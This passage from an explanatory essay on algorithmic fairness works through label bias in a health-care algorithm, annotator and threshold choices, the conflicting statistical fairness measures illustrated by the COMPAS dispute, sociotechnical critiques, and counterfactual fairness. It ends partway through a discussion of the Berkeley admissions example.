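The best evidence on the choice of label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programs that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so many hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to rank patients. By industry estimates, such tools are used to score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had rare outside access to the inputs, scores and label of one widely used algorithm, along with records of how ill the patients turned out to be.

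The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured and receiving primary care through one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

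Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26.3% more active chronic conditions on average (4.8 compared with 3.8). They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at any given score.

The disparity came from the label, because the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict what a patient would cost in the coming year. It forecast cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so an accurate forecast of cost ranked them below equally sick white patients.

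This would have been easy to miss in overall spending, because the average Black patient cost 12% more than the average white patient ($8,442 against $7,540) but also had 58% more chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20).

A lack of insurance can't explain the spending gap, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, work and childcare as obstacles to care, along with patients' distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients, randomly assigned to doctors, took up more preventive care if the doctor was Black. By choosing cost as the label, the designers carried this existing inequality in access into the scores.

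To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
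| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A team that mainly wanted to find expensive patients could defend the first row, and one that wanted to find the sickest could defend the last. Compared with the first row, the last captures about a quarter less of the cost and 41% more of the illness, and nearly doubles the share of Black patients. But I expect most people would find the middle row the most awkward for the manufacturer.

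Such programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so even a team that cared only about savings had a reason to predict avoidable cost instead of total cost.

The study's abstract gives a larger figure, which comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the swap used data on how ill each patient turned out to be, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions. The 26.7% in the table is therefore a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

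Doctors could have corrected the ranking but mostly didn't. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same patients, features and training process. With the new label, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

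The new label may still understate the needs of Black patients, because people who have trouble seeing a doctor are more likely to go undiagnosed.

### Features and categories

Leaving race out of the inputs did not fix the faulty label. Other decisions about features can help one disadvantaged person and hurt another. For example, a lender that ignores rent and phone payments will turn away reliable people with short credit histories, such as recent immigrants, for lack of evidence. If it counts those payments, it can approve these people, but it will also mark down applicants with irregular incomes who sometimes pay late.

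Categories cause problems even when everyone agrees on which feature to use. CarCorp's suppliers reported credit scores in different ranges. One might put a person with a score of 510 in the range 501–550, above the cut-off of 500, while another put the same person in 476–525, which straddles it. If a team treats the straddling range as below 500, it leaves that person off the dealers' lists, but if it treats the range as above 500, it sends dealers people they will reject at once. CarCorp had a large number of records in this range.

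### The people who label the examples

People are paid to create some labels. A website that wants to detect abusive comments, for example, needs people to read thousands of comments and mark the abusive ones. People who rate and instruct language models do similar work. A majority vote usually settles disagreements, so the choice of annotators is important.

Suppose a comment uses a word that one community uses affectionately. Only 10% of people in that community would call the comment abusive, but 70% of outsiders would. Two teams each ask five annotators and go with the majority. The first team recruits from a pool in which 20% of people belong to the community, so the chance that a given annotator calls the comment abusive is

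0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 70% = 58%

and the chance that at least three out of five do so is about 65%. The second team's pool is half community members. The chance for one annotator is then 40%, and the chance of an "abusive" label is about 32%. If all the annotators came from the community, it would be under 1%. A model trained on the first team's labels would delete many more of the community's harmless comments, and testing it against those same labels would show it working well.

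Judgements about fairness can vary from person to person. For an experiment on software teams, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, 2026) had three reviewers label 24 proposed features of a loan system as good for fairness, risky for fairness or neutral. The reviewers came from software engineering, human-computer interaction and the social sciences, and they needed three rounds of discussion and rewording to agree on every label. Three people are too few to tell whether their different backgrounds were the cause, but a team with only one of them would not have discovered the disagreement.

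### Thresholds and tests

A threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a welfare office has a model that gives the probability *p* that a claim is fraudulent, and that the probabilities are accurate. Let *a* be the harm of investigating an honest claimant and *b* the harm of missing a fraud. Investigating a claim has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a*, and leaving it alone has an expected harm of *pb*. Investigating does less harm when

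*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A team that considers the two mistakes equally bad will investigate claimants who score above 50%. A team that considers a missed fraud nine times as bad will investigate those above 10%, and nine out of ten claimants who score just over that line will be honest. The second team will miss less fraud, so taxpayers will lose less money to it, but more honest claimants will be investigated. The data can't determine *a* and *b*, so someone has to choose them, even if only by accepting the software's default setting.

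In practice, capacity often determines the threshold. A hospital with places for 3% of its patients will set it near the 97th percentile, whatever the formula recommends. This choice determines how sick a patient has to be to get help, though the hospital's managers may think of it as a budget decision.

Finally, a team chooses what to test and for whom. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used health algorithms, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that relied on this comparison would not have learned of the racial gap in health.

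The choice of groups can also hide a problem. In this invented example, a system makes mistakes about the following shares of people, with equal numbers in each cell:

| | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Women | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A team that tests a system by sex and then by race could find a 20% error rate for each group and miss that Black men and white women have three times the error rate of everyone else. Testing combinations of sex and race would reveal the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study, which compared Black with white patients and could not examine combinations of racial and ethnic identities. Testing more combinations leaves fewer people in each, which makes the estimates noisier and limits how many combinations a team can usefully test.

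### Whether it matters who the engineers are

In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue that the shortage of women and minorities in statistics and machine learning "directly contributes to the creation of unfair algorithms". Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested part of this claim in a large randomised experiment.

Researchers asked about 400 engineers to each write a program that predicted people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. Around four-fifths of the engineers were taking a university machine learning course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each program predicted scores for 20,000 people whose real results the researchers knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions in total. The researchers also ran the programs on pairs of applicants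 who were identical except for gender.

The engineers were split at random into four groups:

- One group got biased training data.
- One got representative training data.
- One got the biased data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- One got the biased data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples.

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from its effect on engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when they had it. The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs.

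The lack of evidence is less informative for some demographic groups than for others. Women made up 29% of the engineers, or about 115 people, which is enough to reveal a large difference. Only about 5% of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, and they were spread over four groups.

Engineers' backgrounds did matter in another way. Two men were more likely to make the same mistakes than a man and a woman were, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy. If two programs' errors each have variance *σ*² and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

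*σ*²(1 + *ρ*) / 2

If the errors in two men's programs had a made-up correlation of 0.8, and those in a man's and a woman's had one of 0.4, averaging each pair's predictions would cut the error variance by 10% and 30%. This is a good reason to combine work from different people, but averaging doesn't remove a mistake they all make. If both programs underrate women by five points, their average does too.

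The reminder had a similar limitation. It made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less scattered, and it reduced systematic error only a little. That makes it hard to agree with Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz that reminders are among the most effective ways to get engineers to improve fairness. The technical paper reduced bias for engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. The four-page summary of the experiment gives the direction of most of these effects but not their size.

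The larger problem is that the researchers chose the task, the label and the data, so the engineers' backgrounds could affect only the coding. The label was also a good one. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the advance registration of the experiment, describes the biased data as a "dataset of convenience", a sample skewed against women, with test scores as the outcome. The bias was therefore in the sample, not the label. If the researchers had handed out hospital records with cost as the label, even the most careful engineer could have produced a model that predicted cost accurately but ranked Black patients too low.

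The experiment also makes "biased data" and "biased programmers" look more separate than they are. In a company, someone on the team usually picks the convenient dataset. Kusner and Loftus give the example of face detection software that struggles with Black faces, probably because its developers trained it mostly on white ones. A more diverse team might have noticed this before writing any code, but an experiment that gives participants the data can't test that.

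Newer work looks at those earlier decisions, but the evidence is thin. Magalhães and colleagues asked 27 pairs of software students to prioritize 24 loan features. In 13 of the pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+. Those pairs averaged 6.92 fairness-supporting decisions out of a possible 16, compared with 6.50 for the other 14. They rejected more of the risky features (5.23 out of 8, against 4.29) but gave top priority to fewer of the good ones (1.69 against 2.21). The researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was too small. They also grouped the pairs only after the task, so other differences between the students could explain the result. The study's title claims much more than a difference of 0.42 decisions can support.

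Other studies rely more on what developers report. In *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), practitioners treated a lack of developer diversity and a lack of fairness tests as warning signs. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) lists six ways diversity could help, but says only that it "might help reduce algorithmic biases". A better experiment would be to give a few hundred teams a hospital's raw records, ask them to find the patients who most need help, and let them choose the label to predict.

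## Measures of fairness and why they conflict

Once a team has chosen a label, it can test its model by comparing the predictions for each group with what later happened. Different ways of making that comparison can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In the decade after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, specialists in educational and employment testing proposed statistical definitions of fairness, and by the mid-1970s they knew that the definitions conflicted. According to *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023), that research had mostly died out by the end of the 1970s, probably in part because nobody could agree on what made a difference unfair. It revived in 2016, after a dispute over a risk score that American courts were using, and researchers discovered the conflict again.

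### Five measures from one table

Suppose a court uses a model to score 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, A and B, for their risk of a new arrest within two years. The model gives everyone a score of either 60% or 10%, and the court flags those who score 60%. Two years later, the invented results look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest (true positives) | 360 | 120 |
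| Flagged, no new arrest (false positives) | 240 | 80 |
| Not flagged, new arrest (false negatives) | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest (true negatives) | 360 | 720 |

The *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 40% in A and 20% in B. The other measures follow from the same eight numbers:

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ everyone | 60% | 20% |
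| False positive rate | false positives ÷ everyone with no new arrest | 40% | 10% |
| False negative rate | false negatives ÷ everyone with a new arrest | 10% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ everyone flagged | 40% | 40% |
| Calibration | new arrests among people who scored 60%, and among people who scored 10% | 60%, 10% | 60%, 10% |

Group A could complain that the court flags three times as many of its members. Equal *selection rates* would answer that complaint, and the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, applies a loose version of this test to hiring. Moritz Hardt and colleagues, whom Baer, Gilbert and Wells quote in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019), object that an employer could equalise selection rates by hiring the best applicants from one group and random people from the other. They also object that even a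 model that never made a mistake would fail the test when base rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to jobs and university places but hard to justify for predicting crime.

A defendant from A who stayed out of trouble has a more personal complaint. The court flagged 40% of such people in A but only 10% in B, so their *false positive rates* are unequal. (Dividing the same false positives by everyone in the group gives the *false positive share*, here 24% and 8%, which is easy to confuse with the rate.)

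Who could object to unequal *false negative rates* depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to jail, a false negative benefits the person who avoids it, and those who could object are the people in A who were arrested again and were treated more strictly than their counterparts in B. If a flag leads to extra medical care, a false negative means the hospital overlooked a sick patient.

The *false discovery rate* matters to people the court has flagged and to the judge, who needs to know whether a flag is equally good evidence against members of both groups. It is in this case, because 60% of flagged people in each group had a new arrest. That 60% is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), and the false discovery rate is 1 − PPV, or 40%.

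*Calibration* extends this requirement to every score, so that in each group, 60% of the people who score 60% have the predicted outcome. With only two scores, calibration guarantees equal false discovery rates, but with more than two it doesn't. If the flagged members of one group mostly scored 90% and those of the other mostly scored 60%, flags would be wrong more often in the second group, even though every score was accurate.

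So a critic of this model could cite the first three measures, and a defender could cite the last two.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict comes from an identity, published by Chouldechova, that follows from the definitions in a few steps. For a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates.

1. The number of people with the outcome is *pN*. The model catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are *p*(1 − FNR)*N* true positives.
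2. Among flagged people, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives. For every true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives.
3. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9 = 40%, and for group B it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 10%, as in the table.

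If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the second and third factors are equal for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. The exception is a PPV of 100%, which makes both false positive rates zero. A model that misses some people but never wrongly flags anyone could therefore be equal on all three measures, but few models of human behaviour avoid false positives entirely.

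The court can choose which measure to equalise, but each choice makes another measure worse. To bring A's false positive rate down to 10% while keeping PPV at 60%, it would have to miss 77.5% of the people in A who go on to have a new arrest. It could instead equalise both error rates at about 31%. With only these two scores available, that would mean not flagging about 140 people in A who scored 60% and flagging about 185 people in B who scored 10%. Of the people flagged, 60% in A and 36% in B would then go on to have a new arrest.

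Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores rather than flags. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The court's model meets only the calibration condition. Among people with no new arrest, the average predicted risk is 30% in group A and 15% in group B. Among people with a new arrest, it is 55% in group A and 40% in group B.

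The theorem is that all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The reason is short. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Then

*p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to *p*(1 + *x* − *y*) = *x*

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, this equation gives both groups the same *p*, unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1). The argument does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that any score that nearly meets all three conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions.

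*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) groups the criteria into three families: equal distributions of scores, equal error rates at every threshold, and scores that mean the same thing in both groups. When base rates differ between the groups, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of them. The paper also proves that passing a finite checklist of criteria never certifies a model as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will reveal a difference. This result is less damning than it sounds, since the proof counts every difference in the data as a possible violation, including differences that nobody would object to.

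### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire about matters such as past arrests, employment and crime among friends and family. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked 7,214 of them against arrest records for the following two years. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. The results below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, with the base rates worked out from its counts:

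| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS risk-assessment tool was biased, because Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have had a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. The rearrest rates for defendants with such scores support this, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again.

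Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova confirmed on the same data that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had similar positive predictive values across groups, but that its error rates differed widely between them. Some critics had said that a cut-off score of 4 was too low, but the gap in error rates persisted when the cut-off was raised to 7.

The identity shows how much of the gap was unavoidable. If COMPAS had the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would have produced a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants, compared with 23% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that matching the white false positive rate at the same PPV would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28%.

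*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's dataset had inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it lowers the positive predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Baer and colleagues seem right that the impossibility results turned a statistical disagreement into a philosophical one. ProPublica counted how many of the people who were not arrested again had been flagged by the tool, while Northpointe counted how many of the people it flagged were arrested again. More data would not have settled which measure mattered more. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy still used the case in 2026, in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, to show that audits of the same data can contradict each other when nobody specifies the criterion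 in advance.

### Whether the conflict matters

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most of these measures are not requirements of fairness, so it doesn't matter that a model cannot satisfy them together. In his example, everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses each label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It is hard to see how this could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

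Suppose, though, that room A has 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance, while room B has 10 people at 60% and 10 at 40%. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in A and 40% in B, the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, and the PPV is 75% in A and 60% in B. These rates differ because room B has more people whose results are hard to predict. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, the predictions satisfy only calibration.

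This is a good argument against treating a gap in error rates as proof of bias, though Hedden accepts that such a gap can still be evidence. He also acknowledges that the example leaves out a lot. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and the room did not influence which coins they got. In *People are not coins* (2023), Hertweck summarises a reply based on another difference, which is that each coin comes with its own label, while most models make predictions about a person from data about similar people.

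Calibration is also a weak test on its own. In the court example, a model could score defendants only by their group, giving everyone in A 40% and everyone in B 20%. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, and a threshold of 30% would flag all of A and none of B. Hedden could object that this model relies on group membership, but calibration does not test how a model works.

Another reply is that nobody needs exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, let the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV each differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They found many combinations that satisfied all three limits when base rates were less than 20 points apart. COMPAS illustrates this. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the identity permits these results:

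| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 28% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 45% |
| PPV | 65% | 60% |

The figures for white defendants are close to the real ones. To get the figures for Black defendants, a court would have to flag far fewer of them, most likely by setting a higher threshold for them. It would then be treating people with the same score differently because of their race. Mathematically, the measures of fairness can be reconciled more than the word "impossibility" suggests, but doing so can create a new complaint of unfairness.

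Bell and colleagues also looked for nearly fair selections in five real datasets. In Ukrainian school exams, they found such selections over a wide range of sizes for mathematics, where the rural and urban base rates were 12 points apart. They found none for German, where the gap was 18 points, and none for boys and girls on the Ukrainian language exam, where the gap was only 6 points but the outcome was rare. Their search program used everyone's actual outcome to choose whom to select, so it showed that a nearly fair selection existed, but a real model would have to find one without knowing the outcomes.

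Ben Green argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) that the conflict comes from studying a single decision in isolation. He would have reformers ask why the base rates differ and what the decision does to people, as well as how to adjust the score. (Critics call the broader mistake of reducing fairness to a formula the *formalism trap*.) A result in Chouldechova's paper supports part of his case. If a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average extra penalty for harmless members of one group is

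size of the penalty × difference in false positive rates

In the court example, the difference is 30 percentage points. If a flag means 20 extra days in jail, harmless defendants in A serve six more days on average than those in B. If it means two extra days, the gap is 0.6 days, and if it means a text message reminding people of their court date, few people have reason to complain. The court can change what a flag leads to without changing the model. The measures still conflict, but the conflict has smaller consequences for defendants. Green's approach is less useful to an official who has to set a threshold next week and has no power over jail or policing.

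### When the record is wrong

All the measures above except the selection rate compare predictions with the recorded label as if it were correct. A model can therefore score well on them by matching biased records.

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 people in each group commit another crime, but the police arrest all 400 in A and only 200 in B. Checked against the arrest records, a model that predicted these arrests perfectly would pass every test of error rates, false discovery rates and calibration. Yet it would flag twice as many people in A as in B for the same behaviour. Measured against actual crimes, its false negative rate would be zero in A and 50% in B.

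Both sides in the COMPAS dispute used arrests to measure reoffending. Chouldechova points out that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people with no new arrest may have reoffended. If the police catch one group more often than another, both sides' figures could be misleading. The health-care algorithm is a clearer example of a problem with the label. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients but underestimated Black patients' needs.

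Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why more testing against the same records cannot solve this. They call the qualities that a decision-maker cares about (*Y\** in the notation for label bias) the *construct space*, and the data that stand in for them the *observed space*. Since nobody can observe the constructs directly, any guarantee of fairness needs an assumption about them. Two are common:

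- *What you see is what you get*: the data reflect people's real qualities closely enough to compare them.
- *We're all equal*: the groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so a gap between them in the data comes from somewhere else.

The choice between these assumptions determines which measures make sense. If the court's records are accurate, people in A reoffend twice as often as people in B, and error rates and calibration measure what they are supposed to. Forcing equal selection rates would then mean flagging safer people in B ahead of riskier people in A. If the two groups reoffend at the same rate, the gap in arrests reflects policing, and equal selection rates are the natural goal. Friedler and colleagues prove that methods that equalise outcomes prevent discrimination under the "we're all equal" assumption. If the groups differ, the same methods can discriminate against whichever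 group does better at the task.

Both assumptions can be wrong, because a group may offend somewhat more and the police may also watch it more closely. Yeom and Tschantz (2018) note in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* that the true rates typically can't be measured, so people have to make assumptions about them. Outside evidence, such as the drug survey in Oakland, can sometimes narrow the choice of assumptions.

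But evidence can't fully settle the question, because "we're all equal" can also be a moral claim. On this reading, groups may differ today for reasons outside their members' control, such as worse schools, but people should not be disadvantaged for those differences. A university could accept that its test scores were accurate and still take this view.

If the groups' true base rates are equal, much of the conflict between the measures also comes from the records. The identity then allows a model to have the same error rates and the same PPV in both groups, measured against what people actually did. The court can't calculate those figures because its files record only arrests.

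## The argument that a model cannot capture social context

The court in the last example could not tell whether its model was fair, because its files did not show how often people really reoffend. Some critics think that every attempt to certify a model as fair runs into a problem of this kind. Their argument has four steps:

1. Measures of a model's fairness use only the variables inside it: the features, the prediction, the label and the group.
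2. Whether a difference in treatment is wrongful also depends on facts outside the model, such as how the difference arose, how the decision-maker went about deciding, and what happens to people as a result.
3. Nobody can turn all of those facts into variables.
4. So no property of the model is enough to make it fair.

Because of step 2, the same gap in false positive rates mattered much more when a flag led to jail than when it led to a text reminder.

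Critics use this argument to support three conclusions of different strengths. The mildest is that passing a fairness test is not enough, because a model can pass and still be part of an unjust process. This conclusion depends only on the first two steps. A stronger one, the third step, is that social context can never be fully encoded, so adding variables will always leave out something that matters. The strongest is that institutions should not use models for serious decisions. That doesn't follow from the four steps, because a court without a model still has to make decisions, and its other methods may be worse.

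### Three frames and five traps

The best-known version of the argument came from inside the field, in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* by Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019). They blamed abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a component only by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Abstraction makes code reusable, but they argued that fairness is a property of courts and workplaces, and a model is only one component of those.

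"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" distinguishes three frames that a developer can put around a problem. In a bail hearing, the *algorithmic frame* contains only the model that links defendants' records to labels. The developer can ask how accurate the model is, but can't define fairness within this frame. The *data frame* adds the data and the groups, so the developer can compare error rates or alter the training examples. Common fairness measures belong to this frame. The *sociotechnical frame* also includes the people and institutions that act on the model's score. A defendant cares about whether the hearing ends in release, bail or jail, and a judge decides that.

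The *framing trap* is ending a fairness analysis too early, such as at a tool's recommendations rather than the decisions people make with them. Suppose a tool recommends jail for 30% of defendants in each of two groups, A and B, and its vendor guarantees that these rates are equal. Judges override a third of the recommendations to jail people in A and two-thirds of those in B, and follow the tool otherwise. The court then jails 20% of A and 10% of B, even though the tool's recommendations meet the vendor's guarantee.

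Judges depart from scores in practice. Movva cites a study of Kentucky, where judges did not always use the scores and used them in different ways when they did.

A tool can also change the behaviour of the people around it, and overlooking this is called the *ripple effect trap*. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased the number of lenient decisions by 50%, probably because judges could use it to defend the decision if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime. A fairness test of the underlying score would not detect this effect.

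Ripple effects can also change how defendants behave and what the institution tries to achieve. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested, and defendants who know how the answer will be used have a reason to lie. Selbst and colleagues list seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence. A risk score at sentencing serves mainly one of them, keeping dangerous people locked up, and judges who see the score in every case may give that purpose more weight.

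The *portability trap* is moving a tool to a setting its designers did not have in mind. Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. Classification software is easier to move than a generator, so the mistake is harder to notice. A company and a court could run the same code, but a hiring screen that wrongly lets someone through wastes an hour of an interviewer's time, whereas a false positive in court can keep a harmless person in jail.

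The *formalism trap* is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. Firing a woman because of her sex is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be lawful. The outcome is the same in both cases, so a measure based only on outcomes cannot tell them apart. Selbst and colleagues add that people disagree about what fairness requires and change their minds over time, and that fixing one definition in code takes a side in that disagreement.

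Lastly, the *solutionism trap* is assuming that the answer must be technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could buy a risk score, or it could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence by default and might then need no score for them. A developer who starts from the model never compares these options.

Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. Researchers can measure how judges respond to a score, as Albright did, and a careful developer can use the results. The formalism trap is harder to overcome because more data would not settle what people mean by fairness.

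### Causal definitions of fairness

Step 1 is not true of every definition of fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed one that depends on how the data came about. It needs a *causal model*, a set of equations that give each variable as the result of other variables and of unobserved background factors. A prediction is *counterfactually fair* to a person in group *a* with other features *x* if, for any other group *a′*,

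P(prediction if the person were in *a*, given *x* and *a*) = P(prediction if the person were in *a′*, given *x* and *a*)

One of their examples is car insurance. An insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can't observe aggression. It can observe how strongly a driver prefers red cars, and aggressive drivers prefer them more. Members of group A also like red cars for unrelated reasons, although they are no more aggressive than anyone else. In made-up numbers,

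preference for red = aggression + 2 (the 2 applies only in group A)

Take a driver from A whose preference is 5. To find out whether a price is fair, the insurer does the following:

1. It works out the background factor from the known facts, so aggression is 5 − 2 = 3.
2. It switches the driver's group to B.
3. It recalculates everything that depends on group, so the preference falls to 3, while aggression stays at 3.

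A price based on the preference alone would change with the driver's group, so it is unfair. If the insurer uses both preference and group, it can recover the aggression score of 3, and the price stays the same whatever the driver's group. The insurer therefore has to use the protected attribute, rather than delete it, to set a fair price.

A formal definition can therefore take some history into account, but Kusner and colleagues assume somebody already has the right causal model. In one of their diagrams, whether people repay a loan depends on whether they have a job, which depends on their group, their qualifications and whether the employer was prejudiced. As with the admission rates in the postcode example, a gap in employment could come from prejudice or from a difference in qualifications. The analyst has to decide between these explanations before applying the definition, so the social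 context still comes from outside the data, as an assumption.

Researchers also disagree about how much the causal definition adds. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, meaning equal selection rates across groups, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially changed to satisfy counterfactual fairness. On several datasets, two simple methods were both fairer and more accurate than three existing counterfactual methods. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that the two definitions are equivalent.

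The first half of Rosenblatt's claim holds if the background factors have the same distribution in both groups. Predictions that would not change with a person's group must then have the same distribution in both groups too. But the background factors can be distributed differently, for example when a country mostly admits engineers from one place and refugees from another. Immigrants from the two places will then differ in ways that their nationality did not cause. A lender could treat each person as it would if they had come from the other place and still approve the two groups at different rates.

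### The same person with a different sex

Counterfactual fairness also assumes that "the same person in another group" has a definite meaning. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that the phrase has no definite meaning for sex or race.

They discuss a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments the gap vanished, because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place. These invented figures for two departments reproduce the overall rates:

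| Department | Men: admitted / applied | Women: admitted / applied | Admission rate for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 380 / 760 | 200 / 400 | 50% |
| Literature | 60 / 240 | 150 / 600 | 25% |
| Both | 440 / 1,000 | 350 / 1,000 | 44% for men, 35% for women |

A causal analysis divides the nine-point gap into a direct effect of sex on admission and an indirect effect through the choice of department. Changing the sex on an application to either department makes no difference, so the direct effect is zero. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, 44% of them would get in, so the indirect effect accounts for the whole gap.

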